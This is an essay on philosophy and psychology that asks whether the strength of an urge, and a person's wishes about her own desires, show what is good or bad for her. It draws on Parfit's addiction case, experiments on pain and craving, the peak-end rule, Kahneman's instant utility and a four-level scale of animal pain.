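Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any good in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good life. On this view, wanting to be rid of an urge is usually evidence that one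 doesn't value what the urge is for.

But a wish not to have an urge needn't be evidence that the urge is bad to have. The squash player may feel only a rather enjoyable rush of anger and still wish he weren't the sort of man who feels it.

### A strong desire that is satisfied every morning

The British philosopher Derek Parfit used a different addict to argue against adding up people's desires. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you have plenty of the drug and never do. You spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted, since the only practical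 drawback is having to carry the drug with you.

Parfit calls a theory of well-being "summative" if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger numbers for more intense desires, and adds them up. As an invented example, suppose your desire for the injection has a strength of 9 every morning and your wish to be cured has a strength of 3 every day. After a year, the fulfilled desires add up to 365 × 9 = 3,285 and the unfulfilled ones to 365 × −3 = −1,095, for a total of +2,190. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has greatly benefited you. Changing the units would still leave the total positive.

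It is very hard to believe that the injections make you better off. The morning desires are strong and you fulfil all of them, but you don't enjoy fulfilling them and didn't want to have them. Locke would say that the case is impossible, because he thinks a strong desire must be uncomfortable. A tranquilist might agree that you are no better off, but on the grounds that each morning begins with a craving. Parfit's description leaves open whether you need anything about your experience to change before you reach for the syringe.

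The obvious repair is the simplest meta-preference test, which ignores any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this test because it implies that great pain can't be bad for the person who feels it. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike the state, it wouldn't be painful. So the repaired theory ignores her desire to escape.

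Parfit therefore appeals to what he calls global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference for a life without the addiction is global. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed it, so there is no need to count them again. The part of a life can presumably be short. When the novel reader says she wouldn't have missed her evening, she is judging the evening as a whole, including the pull of the book and tomorrow's tiredness.

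Parfit thinks countless ordinary cases have the same structure as the addiction case. In his extreme example, someone can have either fifty wonderful years or an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. The small fulfilled desires in the endless life will eventually add up to more than anything the fifty years contain. But Parfit thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had, and he doesn't believe the endless life would be better for him.

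### Disliking a sensation and wanting it to stop

In 1984 Parfit treated disliking a pain and wanting to be out of it as the same thing. He wrote that all pains are unwanted when experienced, and are worse the more they are unwanted. In *On What Matters* (2011), he separated the two. He says there that a sensation is painful because we dislike it while having it, and that the bad thing is the whole state of having a sensation we dislike. Wanting not to be in that state is a further attitude, which he calls a "meta-hedonic desire". For example, a woman whose foot is in scalding water dislikes the scalding and also wants to stop feeling it.

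She can want not to be in pain at the dentist's tomorrow, but she can't yet dislike a sensation she isn't having. Reasons also bear differently on wanting and disliking. Facts give us reasons, as Parfit (2001) puts it, when they count in favour of having some belief or desire. The fact that the water hurts counts in favour of wanting the feeling to stop, but it is hard to think of anything that would count in favour of disliking the feeling. Some people can't stand the squeak of chalk on a blackboard and others don't mind it, and neither group is making a mistake.

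A meta-hedonic desire is about an experience, not a desire, so despite its name it isn't a meta-preference. This distinction matters for Parfit's argument about pain. When someone in pain says "I'd prefer not to have this desire", she could mean that she would like to stop disliking the sensation, which would end the pain, or that she would like to go on disliking it just as much but no longer want it to stop. The second is far less attractive, since it would put her in the position of Bain's Coolman.

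So we could ignore the urges that people would rather not have and still think that pain is bad for them, as long as pain is bad because of the disliked sensation and not because of the urge to escape it. Heathwood thinks that disliking a sensation is the same as wanting it not to be occurring. But this wanting need not involve a felt push, so he too can ignore the urge and still think that the pain is bad.

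### Two imaginary pills

For any urgent state, we can ask whether a person would take each of two pills. The first removes how the state feels, apart from the urge, and the second removes only the urge. Neither has side effects, and the person is in no danger. Her answer about the first pill expresses a preference about a feeling, which Parfit calls a meta-hedonic desire when she likes or dislikes the feeling. Only her answer about the second expresses a meta-preference. The answers below are guesses about what most people would say.

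| State | Remove the feeling? | Remove only the urge? |
|---|---|---|
| A burn that a doctor has treated | Yes | Yes, but a poor second best |
| Mosquito bite | Yes | Yes, and almost as good |
| Apathetic gloom | Yes | No, she would like more of one |
| Gripping novel | No | No |
| First month without cigarettes | Yes | Yes |
| Longing for a partner whose flight is cancelled | Yes | No |
| Parfit's addict with ample supplies | Nothing to remove | Yes |

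If the urge to escape were all that was bad about the burn, removing the urge would be as good as removing the feeling. But most people would surely choose to remove the feeling. A tranquilist could reply that they are choosing badly because they have never had a pain without craving and can't imagine how little it would matter. This is possible, since hardly anyone has had such a pain. But a tranquilist who gives this reply can't use people's preferences as support here and has to rely on reports like Sotala's of his cold shower.

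The milder states differ. Someone who could get rid of the urge to scratch a mosquito bite would be left with a faint tingle, so the urge seems to have been most of the problem. Someone whose shoe pinches slightly has hardly any urge to get rid of and would just like the pinching to stop. The gloomy person also wants the feeling gone, but her meta-preference may well be for *more* of an urge to get out of bed and see her friends.

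The second question seems most useful for strong desire, because people's answers differ so much. The novel reader would refuse the pill, while the smoker would take it. Watson explains why we might be glad to have an urge even apart from the pleasure of satisfying it. Many people would feel uneasy about a life in which they were never hungry and got their nourishment from tasteless capsules. They think the appetite itself is worth having, not just that people should eat when they're hungry.

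But the woman whose partner's flight is cancelled would also refuse to stop longing for him, and she is miserable. The willing addict would be similar if his supplies ran out. So endorsing an urge doesn't show that the state is good to be in. Nor does wanting to lose an urge show that the state is bad, because Parfit's addict would like to be rid of a desire that causes him no discomfort. In the table, the states that are bad for someone are the ones in which she would remove the feeling. Her attitude to the urge mainly shows whether she endorses what it drives her towards.

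A pill is also only one way to find out what someone wants to want. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner points out that preferences are patterns in what people do and think, and that "a smoker wants to quit" could mean several things. The smoker might take a pill that stopped him smoking, have certain feelings about quitting and talk in certain ways, or try to stop an AI that was learning his preferences from counting smoking among the real ones. He could easily do one of these without the others. For example, someone who has talked about quitting for ten years might still find a reason not to take the pill.

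### Unpleasantness that people want to keep

Even asking about the feeling is an imperfect test, because people sometimes choose to stay in an unpleasant state. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs. Parfit, who takes the example from James Griffin, says that Freud preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, which ranks experiences by which one the person prefers, thinking in torment was the better state for Freud, though Parfit doesn't conclude that the torment was pleasant.

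However, Freud had to accept the pain to keep a clear mind. He would presumably have taken a drug that took away the pain and left his mind clear. His choice shows only that he thought confusion was worse than the pain, which may still have been very bad for him.

Hard exercise often works the same way. A runner on the last hill has burning legs and a strong urge to stop. If she runs only to get fit, she would be happy to have the fitness without the burning. Another runner might not want that, because reaching the top without effort would seem pointless to him. But he may want the run to be hard without wanting his legs to hurt. He would then accept a pill that removed the pain but left him struggling with his breathing and pace. He might still want to keep the urge to stop, because he takes pride in resisting it. We would have to ask him detailed questions to find out whether he values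 anything unpleasant for its own sake.

Grief is the hardest case. Kauppinen's bereaved mother, who sees grief as the right response, may refuse a pill that would end her grief with no side effects. Unlike Freud, she isn't putting up with it to get something else. Someone who thinks her considered preference settles what is bad for her might conclude that her grief isn't bad for her. But if a friend asked how she felt, she would say it was terrible, and she wouldn't think her refusal of the pill contradicted this.

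It seems more reasonable to say that her grief is bad for her in how it feels, and that she wants it anyway. She might think she would be a worse mother without it, or that it is the last thing she can do for her child. These may be good reasons for her to grieve, but they don't make the grief feel any less bad.

### Meta-preferences that come from shame

So far we have assumed that people judge their own desires reasonably well. But suppose a man has learned from his parents that homosexuality is disgusting and wrong. When he notices that he is attracted to a friend, he is repelled and desperately wants the desire to go away. Like the unwilling addict, he has a desire that he wants to lose. If wanting to lose a desire showed that a person doesn't value its object, we would have to say that this man doesn't value love with another man, and that a pill to remove the attraction would give him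 what he really wants. Many people would say instead that his upbringing gave him a meta-preference he would be better off without.

It isn't even clear which of his desires is the higher one. We could also describe him as feeling disgust at the thought of sex with his friend and wishing he didn't, because he likes his friend so much. The disgust would then be the first-order state that he would like to lose.

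Watson can deal with some such cases. He says people can be as alienated from attitudes absorbed from their culture as from their appetites. For example, someone who grew up thinking that divorce is always wicked may still feel averse to it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson doesn't count this aversion among her values. Likewise, if the ashamed man sees nothing wrong with being gay when he thinks about it calmly, his shame isn't among his values.

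But he may be calm and still believe his desires are wrong. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. If this man would say the same in a cool and honest moment, then by Watson's account he doesn't value sex.

Lewis's ideal conditions might help if they include having true beliefs. If the first man didn't believe that homosexuality is wrong, he probably wouldn't want to change. But an addict's wish to lose her desire for heroin also depends on beliefs, such as that heroin is ruining her health and leaving her no time for anything else she cares about. If someone invented a harmless heroin that didn't take over people's lives, she might not mind wanting it. The main difference is that her beliefs are true and his is false. So to tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether homosexuality is wrong or bad for him,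 and we can't learn that from his meta-preference.

The example of addiction may also have led philosophers to overrate the test. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) starts with the familiar case of Sandra, who wants heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people think that her desire for heroin isn't part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has a deep aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with her friends, who all use the drug. If people judged by her wish, they would say that the aversion isn't part of her true self. According to Knobe, studies find that people tend to say the opposite, because they count whatever draws a person towards something good as part of their true self.

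To avoid this influence, Knobe suggests a case in which neither option seems better. Sandra feels drawn to one university subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. He says most people think the unreflective desire is more truly hers. These findings are about how people ordinarily think of the self, and people could be wrong about it. But the findings weaken the argument from the unwilling addict, since we may side with him against his urge because we already think the drug is bad for him, rather than because he has a meta-preference.

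### Endorsement that someone produces, and levels that conflict

Parfit's argument about the addictive drug relies on your continuing to regret the addiction. It wouldn't apply if the drug also changed your meta-preferences, so that you became as delighted with your condition as Frankfurt's willing addict. Parfit discusses a harmless case in which preferences depend on what one chooses. Someone can spend the evening at a party or at home with *King Lear*, and whichever he chooses, he will be glad that he did. We can't say that each evening was better than the other, so Parfit compares the strength of the two preferences. If the person would be only mildly glad that he chose the party but very glad that he chose the play, the play gives him the better evening.

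Applying this to the improved drug gives a troubling result. Without the injection, you would be mildly glad not to be an addict. With it, you would be overjoyed to be one. So the addiction seems better for you, even though the drug produced the preference that makes it better. We could count only preferences that arose in the right way, but then we would need to explain which ways are right. Education and friendship also change what people want to want. Steiner notes that someone who develops more empathy will probably change some of her meta-preferences too, and that these changes affect how she develops further.

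In other cases, the person's meta-preferences give no clear answer. Frankfurt thinks second-order desires can conflict so badly that a person has no preference about which desire should move him. Such a person may be unable to act, or may act without feeling that he has taken any part in it. The bereaved mother may want to hold on to her grief on some days, to be free of it on others, and sometimes both at once, and there may be no fact about which she really prefers.

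A meta-preference can also be clear and have no effect. In *What is it like to be an addict*, the philosopher Flanagan writes that he sincerely told himself, his family and his doctors that he wanted not to use, and then repeatedly used. An economist who went only by his choices would conclude that he preferred using. That seems wrong, and his case is probably the best evidence that we can learn something from people's meta-preferences that we can't learn from their behaviour.

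### Babies and animals

Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals as wantons, meaning that they have desires but no preferences about which desires should move them. If an urge were evidence about a creature's good only when the creature endorsed it, a baby's frantic efforts to get away from a hot radiator would be no evidence of what is good or bad for the baby. Yet a burn is obviously bad for a baby. So the badness of pain can't depend on the sufferer having a view about her own desires.

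Frankfurt may be wrong about some animals, but this would be difficult to show. Some of the rats in Nguyen and Berridge's experiments worked to turn on the laser that attracted them to an electrified rod. This doesn't show that they wanted to want the rod, because they may simply have liked the stimulation, or felt drawn to it as they were to the rod. We can't ask a rat, as we can a person, whether it would like to lose an urge and keep the feeling, so we can see only which outcomes it works for.

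We can't use this test on babies and animals, so we have to rely on other signs of how they feel. This is a serious limitation, because their urges are the ones we most need to interpret.

### Correcting false alarms

For adults, meta-preferences can correct some of the errors of relying on urgency alone. In the earlier example with 100 moments, the person felt urgency in 52, of which 24 (about 46%) were bad. Suppose we discard every urgent moment in which she would choose to keep the urge. If she would keep it in 21 of the 28 harmless moments, as the novel reader does, and in 4 of the 24 bad ones, as the woman at the airport does, 27 moments remain, of which 20 (about 74%) are bad. But we have also discarded four bad moments, so we detect only 20 of the 30 bad moments (67%), down from 24 (80%).

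These numbers are invented, and with enough grief or longing in someone's life the correction would do more harm than good. It would work better if we also asked about the feeling itself, since the woman at the airport would say that she wants the misery to stop. We would then use her answer about the urge mostly to explain why she is unhappy, or to decide whether to help her get what she wants or help her stop wanting it. Watson notes that the discomfort of a desire is a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or with tranquillisers or a cold shower. Unlike the woman at the airport, the smoker would welcome help losing the desire without satisfying it.

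A frustrated meta-preference may also make a state worse in its own right. Frankfurt describes the unwilling addict as estranged from himself and a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. That sounds like a bad way to live, even when the drug causes no pain. People in Hofmann's study were also less happy when their desires conflicted with their goals. If so, what someone wants to want occasionally helps make her state good or bad. But the wanton addict can't be estranged from himself in this way, and his withdrawal symptoms hurt just as much.

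## Judgements made inside and outside the urgent state

People's views of their own urges depend partly on when we ask them. A smoker who would gladly take a pill at breakfast to lose his urge might refuse the same pill at a party that evening. People also often value relief much more highly during an urgent state than they did when calm. On the distortion reading, the urgent state makes relief seem more valuable than it is. On the forgetting reading, the calm judgement is the mistaken one, because the calm person can't recall how bad the state was.

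The economist George Loewenstein thinks people find it extremely hard to imagine being in a different emotional state from their present one, which he calls a "hot/cold empathy gap". Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, mention an experiment in which people who had not yet tried some general knowledge questions underestimated how curious they would become about the answers. So failing to foresee the strength of an urge doesn't always mean failing to foresee something bad. The novel reader probably didn't expect at eight o'clock that she would still be reading at one in the morning, but she hasn't found reading worse than she expected.

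### Anaesthesia in labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, recorded women's preferences about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. As Read and Loewenstein describe the study, the women had given birth before. Many said they didn't want an anaesthetic for the next birth and then changed their minds. If they underestimated the pain when planning, they did so despite having felt it.

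Perhaps pain drew these women's attention away from other things they cared about, such as being fully alert for the birth. Or perhaps they had made their plans without being able to recall what contractions are like. If a woman returned to her original view after the birth, that wouldn't show which explanation was right, because she might be thinking clearly again or might have started to forget the pain.

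Christensen-Szalanski's title points to another explanation, that people discount more distant benefits. Psychologists often write the present value of a future benefit as A/(1 + kD), where A is its full value, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose relief during labour is worth 60 to a woman, and having given birth without an anaesthetic will be worth 100 to her a day later. Let k be 1 per day. Thirty days before labour, the relief is worth 60/31, about 1.9, and the unmedicated birth is worth 100/32, about 3.1, so she plans to do without an anaesthetic. During labour, the relief is worth 60 and the unmedicated birth is worth 100/2, or 50, so she asks for the anaesthetic.

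In this example, the woman changes her mind without changing her estimate of how bad the pain is. This is closer to distortion than to forgetting, since her earlier choice agrees with the full values. But the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that 60 is the right value for the relief. If she chose that figure while calm, she may have set it too low because she had forgotten what labour is like.

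Direct evidence that women forget labour pain is weak. Read and Loewenstein say there is little evidence, apart from Christensen-Szalanski's study, for the popular belief that they forget it quickly. They think the best-controlled study may be one in which Algom and Lubel compared women's reports with the strength of their contractions and found that the women remembered the pain as worse than it had been. But Niven and Brodie found that women who had never given birth rated labour pain as highly as women who had. A mother could therefore rate the pain accurately from general knowledge, without remembering much about her own labour.

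### The price of an extra dose

Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues on 13 people taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, as treatment for heroin addiction. Over eight weeks, the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose. In the main comparison, they would receive whichever they chose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some of these choices just before taking a dose, when they were craving, and others just after.

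The patients valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they had just had a dose. Impatience doesn't easily explain the gap, because the cash and the dose would arrive at the same time. Craving patients valued the extra dose at $75 when they could have it immediately.

The researchers conclude that addicts "under-appreciate the effects of deprivation when they are not actually deprived". This is a natural reading, because the patients would be short of medication again in five days, so those who chose while craving were already in much the same state as the one they had to predict. Their $60 was also closer to the $75 they would pay for immediate relief than $35 was.

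But patients gave the $75 figure while they were craving. Using it as the standard assumes that judgements made during craving are correct, which is the question at issue. The experiment is good evidence that calm patients don't foresee how much they will later be willing to pay, but they may still be right about what the dose is worth. The extra dose also came on top of the regular one, which would presumably have relieved much of the craving already. Patients who were craving may have given that relief too little weight.

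The study had only 13 patients, so the exact prices shouldn't carry much weight. Still, if pain is like drug craving in this respect, the amount people would pay for relief may depend on whether we ask them before or after they take the medicine. That would conflict with a common assumption described in Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009), that estimates of the financial value of pain reflect a stable trade-off between relief and money. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* explains that these estimates inform decisions about treatments and compensation for injury.

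### Accepting pain for money

Read and Loewenstein tested memory more directly. They recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois and asked most of them to hold one hand in water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while unscrewing and tightening a nut and bolt. They told some participants to attend to the cold. Others thought they were taking part in a study of manual dexterity, which distracted them from the cold. A control group only heard a description of the task.

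Participants then considered 15 offers, each combining a payment of $1, $3 or $5 with one, three, five, seven or nine minutes in the water. Half of the people who had felt the cold considered the offers straight away and the rest a week later. Everyone believed one of their answers, picked at random, would count. The table shows how many of the 15 offers each group accepted on average, so a higher number means people were less put off by the pain.

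| Group | Asked at once | Asked a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Attended to the cold | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Distracted | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Never felt the cold | 9.9 | – |

Waiting a week made no significant difference to people who had attended to the cold, but distracted people who waited accepted about twice as many offers as distracted people who answered at once. Read and Loewenstein had predicted this from the psychologist Howard Leventhal's theory that pain has an informational part and an emotional part. They think people who attend to the sensation store information they can use later, while distracted people mostly take in the distress, which they can't re-experience once it has passed.

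On the distortion reading, the distracted people who answered at once were still upset and made too much of a short pain. It is hard to choose between the readings without knowing how many offers a person *should* accept. If we take the steady answers of the people who attended to the cold as a rough standard, about four offers is reasonable. Then 2.6 was too few and 5.6 too many, and both readings are partly right. But this standard is open to doubt. Leventhal found that people who attend to a pain are less distressed by it, so the pain may simply have been less bad for them. (This is surprising, since distraction seems to help children through injections. Perhaps it depends on whether the distraction takes their minds off the fear as well as the sensation.)

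The clearest result comes from the control group, whose members accepted 9.9 offers on average, compared with 4.2 for everyone who had felt the water. Yet the two groups gave almost the same ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be. People can apparently rate pain accurately and still not give it proper weight when they decide. This makes the studies of labour less reassuring, because a woman who remembers that her pain was nine out of ten may still have forgotten why she wanted so badly to end it.

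When participants came back for the draw, they answered the 15 questions again, knowing that the pain could now be only minutes away. On average they accepted 0.63 fewer offers than before. Read and Loewenstein attribute this to how close the pain was, which is similar to explaining the labour study by discounting. Only the distracted group that had first answered immediately accepted slightly more offers the second time, presumably because its memory of the distress had faded.

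Nobody in the experiment made these choices with a hand in the water, so even the immediate answers came from people who had just stopped hurting. In the groups that had already felt the cold, all but one of the people who drew an offer they had accepted kept their hand in for the agreed time, though they could have pulled it out and lost only the extra payment. Few people drew such an offer, so this is only weak evidence that people in pain can keep to a decision they made while calm and well informed.

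### A longer trial with a gentler end

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave people two cold-water trials. In the short one, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the long one.

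Suppose each second in the 14°C water has a badness of 8, and the badness falls steadily from 8 to 5 during the extra 30 seconds, averaging 6.5. The total badness is then 60 × 8 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675 for the long one. But if people judge a past pain by the average of its worst moment and its last, they rate the short trial 8 and the long one (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5. The long trial includes all the pain of the short one plus more, but people remember it as less bad.

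Later research supports this account of memory. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on many kinds of experience. People's overall evaluations had a correlation of 0.58 with the peak and end, and duration had almost no effect. However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end. So people may remember fairly well how bad an experience was in general, and mainly fail to account for how long it lasted.

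The distortion reading can hardly explain this choice, since nobody was in pain when they chose. If an experimenter had offered these people a warm towel after 60 seconds, most would surely have taken it. Their urge to get out at that moment was a better guide to how to spend the next half-minute than their later judgement, though someone might defend that judgement by saying that a gentle ending improves the experience as a whole.

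This mistake seems to depend on choosing from memory. In Read and Loewenstein's experiment, each offer stated how many minutes of pain people would have to endure, and people accepted fewer of the longer ones. A calm person who knows how long a pain will last may therefore judge it better than a calm person relying only on memory, or a person in pain who can think only of escaping it.

Doctors could exploit the effect by letting a painful procedure end slowly, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of doing so. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma for doctors, though they may upset some of our assumptions about pain. A patient who remembers a procedure as tolerable may be more willing to come back for the next one. This benefit could justify a little extra pain, but the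 procedure would still be worse while it lasted.

### Telling distortion from forgetting

Both readings predict that calm and urgent judgements will differ, so finding a difference doesn't favour either reading. We need cases in which the two readings predict different things.

| Test | If calm people forget | If urgency distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Give a calm person a brief sample of the state and ask again once it has worn off | The value of relief rises | Little change |
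| Offer someone who is craving a dose to take when he will already be satisfied | He values it about as little as a calm person does | He still values it highly |
| Ask someone in an urgent state about something that wouldn't relieve it | Little change | His choices change |

Read and Loewenstein's experiment comes close to the first test. People who had spent half a minute in the water a week earlier still accepted far fewer offers than people who had never felt it. Pain was no longer distorting their judgement, so the experience had probably taught them something. This is evidence that calm people without recent experience underrate the pain, but it doesn't show that people in pain judge it correctly.

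The second test would improve on the buprenorphine study. The extra dose in that study was for a time when the patients would be short of medication, so a patient who knew more about craving had good reason to value it highly. He would have no such reason if the extra dose were for the hour after a full one.

The third test provides some evidence. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017) reports an experiment in which 107 people made choices about money, with and without painful heat on the forearm. In pain, they were more inclined to choose a small payment now over a larger one later. They also took more risks with gains, though not with losses. The researchers suggest that people wanted the money to make up for the pain. But the money wouldn't relieve the pain, so the pain seems to have changed their judgement of money while giving them little information about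 it.

*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* reports a similar result for drug craving. People with opioid addiction said how much they would pay for snacks and everyday items, shortly after taking their medication and about a day later. When their craving was stronger, they offered more for things they associated with drug use, but not for other things they found equally desirable. Low mood didn't explain the effect. A snack that reminds someone of heroin presumably does little for withdrawal, so the higher offers look like distortion. We would expect them if craving adds incentive salience to anything connected with the drug. But these patients usually offered less for drug-related things, perhaps to avoid reminders, and craving may instead have weakened that caution without making the snack itself seem better.

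Urgent states don't always make people more impatient. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* finds mixed evidence, though in one study it describes, by Giordano and colleagues, 13 patients discounted both future money and future heroin more steeply after five days without buprenorphine than two hours after a dose. The patients had been dependent on opioids for about 12 years on average. If people with that much experience of craving still underrate it when they are calm, as Badger and colleagues' results suggest, inexperience doesn't explain the mistake.

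### Why labour and drug craving may differ

People in urgent states are often judging both how bad the state is and what to do about it. A woman in labour is well placed to judge how bad her pain is, because she is feeling it. Her judgement also agrees with other evidence, since she would rate the pain as very unpleasant and would probably say later that it had been. Deciding what to do is harder, because it also depends on the risks of the anaesthetic and on how much she wants to do without one. She can think about both more easily in advance.

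If she changes her mind, therefore, neither of her two judgements has to be simply wrong. Before labour, she may have been right about what she wanted from the birth and wrong about how painful it would be. If it is far more painful than she expected, asking for relief is a reasonable response to new information, even if she is desperate when she asks. Her earlier plan deserves more weight if she made it with a good idea of the pain and expected to be tempted to abandon it. The person who kept a hand in the water for the agreed time was in roughly that position.

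Someone who craves heroin also knows better than he would when calm how unpleasant the craving is. But the urge also makes the drug seem good, and he is a poor judge of how good it would be, since 'wanting' can grow while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. Heroin relieves the craving for a few hours but helps to keep the addiction going, so the craving returns, whereas the anaesthetic ends a pain that was going to end anyway. So the distortion reading is more plausible for judgements about the value of heroin than for judgements about the value of pain relief in labour.

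Calm addicts can still learn from what they say when they crave. A patient who has just had his medicine and thinks he can manage without the next dose is probably making the mistake that Badger and colleagues describe. The buprenorphine was a treatment, so paying $60 for more of it may have been wiser than paying $35. A sensible patient might believe what he said while craving about how hard the fifth day is, and so arrange for more medication or stay away from his dealer, without accepting the opinion of heroin he had then.

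Regret is an imperfect test of such decisions, because it is also a calm judgement and can involve forgetting. A man who relapses usually regrets it, while a woman who had the anaesthetic may be glad she did. But someone who is ashamed the next morning of having given in may no longer remember how strong the urge was.

### Learning from pain on purpose

If calm people underrate pain, they might try to correct the mistake by feeling some. In an online discussion of deliberately induced pain, one participant worried that extreme suffering changes people's values as well as informing them. Someone who experiences it without also experiencing extreme pleasure or tranquillity will predictably come to care much more about preventing suffering than about other things people value. Severe pain is also far easier to induce than equally extreme happiness, so anyone who tries to learn about values through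 extreme experiences will tend to learn mostly about suffering.

The person defending the experiment offered to try extreme pleasure as well, and asked how to do it. The critic knew of no cheap, legal, quick and safe way, and objected more fundamentally that extreme experiences tend to unbalance people in unpredictable ways. The critic thought people need fairly benign surroundings to examine their values well, so adding an extreme pleasure could leave someone doubly confused. The critic's own history is a partial exception to the worry about extreme experiences, because after years of depression and anxiety, with some episodes of extreme suffering, they still cared about happiness and suffering roughly equally. Another participant answered that being eaten alive seems quite different from depression, which people can partly get used to.

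Both sides are partly right, because a painful experience can support some conclusions and not others. After half a minute in ice water, a person has good reason to ask for more money before doing it again. She might also be right if she concludes that no amount of joy could make up for an hour of agony. But the pain alone can't have shown her that, because the conclusion compares agony with joy, and she learned nothing new about joy from the ice water.

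We could look for signs that an experience had unsettled someone's values and not just corrected their estimate of how bad pain is. A man who gives more to a pain clinic after a week of terrible toothache has probably learned something about pain. If he also stops caring about his friends and his work, it is harder to see what he could have learned about them from the toothache. It would also help to know whether his new views last, and whether people who have known both great pain and great happiness tend to share them. But views that last aren't necessarily correct, since one frightening experience with a dog can leave someone afraid of dogs for life.

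Deliberately causing oneself pain is also a poor way to learn how much a pain's duration matters. The person stops the experiment, recovers and then judges it from memory, which seems to preserve the worst and last moments but not how long the pain lasted. He may remember vividly how bad the worst second was but have very little idea how much worse an hour would be than a minute.

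## Measuring welfare by the strength of an urge

People who judge a past pain from memory tend to neglect how long it lasted. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman therefore wanted to measure experience as it happens and add up the measurements afterwards. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman 1999) calls the value of a single moment "instant utility". The value of an episode is the sum of instant utility over time, and a person's objective happiness is the average of instant utility. The totals of 480 and 675 for the two cold-water trials were sums of this kind.

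The sum is only as good as the values that go into it. In *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, Alexandrova (2005) explains that Kahneman thinks of instant utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt the current experience. On this definition, a moment is bad to the extent that the person is disposed to interrupt it.

### Wanting a moment to continue or stop

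The definition works for a burn, but it gives odd results elsewhere. Zimmerman, in a review of *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, reports two objections from the book's author, the philosopher Fred Feldman. Someone who thrives on variety may want an enjoyable experience to give way to something new, and someone who is curious may want an experience to continue although it isn't enjoyable. Other cases are already familiar:

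- A tickle would be a terrible moment, because people badly want it to stop.
- Apathetic gloom would be nearly neutral, because the sufferer has so little drive to end it.
- The bereaved mother's grief would be good for her, at least on the days when she wants to hold on to it.
- A contented person drifting off to sleep would be no better off than someone who feels nothing, because she does nothing to prolong the feeling.

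Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, thinks Kahneman seems to defend several theories, many of them about wanting one's present experiences to continue. Kahneman's method also differs from the definition. When a palmtop computer beeps during the day, people rate how strong their positive and negative emotions are, for example from 0 to 10. These ratings would handle most of the problem cases better than the definition does, since the gloomy person would presumably report misery. Kahneman warns that it is risky to infer how an experience feels from what people prefer.

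Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, hoped that brain recordings would eventually replace the questions. The recordings would measure the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which Richard Davidson's team had validated as a measure of the balance between good and bad feelings. But this difference also reflects how strongly someone tends to approach or avoid things. It can't measure both when the two differ, so a man drawn to a cigarette he no longer enjoys might appear to be having a good moment. Recordings would still cover far more of the day than questions prompted by a beeper, which can sample only a few of the roughly 20,000 moments that Kahneman and Riis estimate people live through between waking and sleeping.

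Alexandrova objects to leaving out people's later judgements. A mountaineer may look back on a gruelling expedition and decide it was as good as life gets, whatever she would have reported on the computer during the climb. But Alexandrova accepts that looking back can't change how a past moment felt. Her objection is therefore much stronger against using the sum to measure overall well-being than against using it to measure how bad the climb was while it lasted.

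### Four levels of pain

Animals can't report how they feel, so researchers have to rely on their behaviour. Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, rates the intensity of pain on a four-level scale. It counts any felt negative state as pain, including hunger, fear and frustration, and defines intensity as how unpleasant the state is. But its *Pain Intensity Categories* distinguishes the levels mainly by how much the pain disrupts attention and behaviour.

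| Level | Can the individual ignore it? | Routine activities | What it would give up for relief | Do painkillers work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | Most of the time | Not disrupted | Very little | No effect expected |
| Hurtful | For a while, if distracted | Disrupted to some degree | Some resources, but it takes no extra risks | Typical doses can remove the pain |
| Disabling | Very briefly | Substantially disrupted | Important resources and safety | Only high doses or stronger drugs |
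| Excruciating | No | Impossible | Anything, even its life | It may need anaesthesia |

For example, Welfare Footprint classifies the pain of a bone breaking as Disabling because it captures nearly all of the sufferer's attention, prevents other activities and commonly requires strong painkillers. The classification doesn't depend on the words patients would choose for the pain or on how long it lasts.

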